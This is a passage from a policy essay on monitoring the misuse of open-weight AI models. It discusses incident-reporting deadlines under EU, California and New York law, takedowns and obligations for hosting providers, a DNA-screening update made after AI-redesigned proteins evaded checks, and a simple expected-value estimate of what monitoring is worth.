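The provider of a hosted model can see much more. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that it had detected what it believed was a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude to attack about thirty organisations. It closed the accounts, warned victims and described the group's methods. Anthropic could do this because the attackers' requests passed through its computers. If the attackers had used downloaded weights, the first evidence would probably have come from a victim.

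### Who has to report

The EU's AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay. Under the voluntary code of practice, a developer has two days to make a first report after learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious security breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The code also suggests ways to find out about problems, such as collecting complaints from users, paying people who find flaws and watching public forums and collections of malicious software, all of which still work for open weights.

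In California, SB 53 gives all frontier developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office, or 24 hours to alert an authority if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act will allow 72 hours to report a safety incident. California's emergency office must also accept reports from the public. A critical safety incident there includes harm from a catastrophe, which the law defines as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, so a long series of smaller frauds would probably never appear in these reports.

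All these deadlines start when the developer learns of the incident, and a developer that has published weights may never learn of it. It also has little reason to search hard for incidents involving its own product. Dengue reporting works better because the duty falls on the doctors and laboratories that see the patients, regardless of who released the mosquitoes. The equivalent for AI would be to ask the police, hospitals and companies that investigate cyberattacks to record which model was involved, when they can tell, and report it to one public office. They would often have to write "unknown", but over time the office could see whether the same model kept appearing in the reports.

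### What can still be done once weights are public

Hosting sites can remove dangerous versions. Copies will survive, as they did after Microsoft's failed withdrawals, but Sokhansanj's figures suggest that removing a few popular accounts would still make such models much harder to find. Sites would need a consistent rule for removals and a way to let researchers who study unsafe models keep working.

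Companies that run open models for customers can do more, because they can see requests and close accounts. Many people use the largest models this way, and LameHug depended on such a service. A law could require these companies to verify large customers, keep records for a limited time and act on warnings from the original developer. Such a law would not affect small models that run on a laptop, and customers could move to a careless company abroad.

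People can also protect whatever the model might be used to attack. If investigators find that criminals are using a model to exploit one kind of software flaw, software makers can repair that flaw first. The repair protects against any attacker, human or AI, who tries to exploit the flaw, so nobody has to find the person who downloaded the weights. Defenders can use the same model to find flaws. For example, a hospital's technicians could run it on their own systems, without sending confidential code to another company, and fix the flaws it finds.

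In a recent example from biology, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, used openly available AI models to redesign toxins and other dangerous proteins on a computer. Companies that make DNA to order use programs to check for dangerous sequences, and some of these programs missed many of the redesigned versions because their sequences looked too different from the originals. The researchers worked with the programs' makers on an update, after which the programs caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work.

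Recalling the protein models would have been impossible, and the update made it less necessary. The update still missed about 3% and helps only if DNA companies check their orders. But it shows what good monitoring can achieve, because somebody tested the defence against public models, found the gap and closed much of it before any known attack.

### Whether watching is worth the money

The example from the trial stage can give a rough value for monitoring. A release has a 10% chance of being harmful, with a loss of 500, and releasing now is worth 40 on average. Suppose that monitoring detects a harmful release with probability m, and that people can then prevent a fraction r of the loss. Monitoring adds

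0.1 × m × r × 500 = 50mr.

If monitoring detects 80% of harmful releases and people can then prevent 40% of the loss, it adds 50 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 16, the same gain as a trial that catches half of all harmful releases before publication. If people can prevent only 5% of the loss, monitoring adds only 2.5 even with perfect detection.

For *Wolbachia*, r should be fairly high for most problems, because the infection spreads slowly and a health authority can spray, release more mosquitoes or prepare another strain. For published weights, r depends on the harm. Fraud and attacks on software happen many times, so people can learn from the first cases and prevent many of the later ones. A regulator should require monitoring for these harms and name the people who will act on the results, something Rio lacked for three years.

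Monitoring also helps with decisions about other models. If a regulator learns that criminals ignored one open model and relied on another, it can test the next applicant's model for whatever made the second one useful. Several years of careful monitoring that found little misuse would also be a good reason to relax the rules, provided the monitors had a real chance of detecting it.

An engineered pandemic is different because the first sign of misuse could be the pandemic itself. Monitoring might then help investigators find out what happened, but it would be too late to prevent most of the loss. So a promise to monitor carefully after release should count for very little when a developer asks to publish a model that could help someone start a pandemic.
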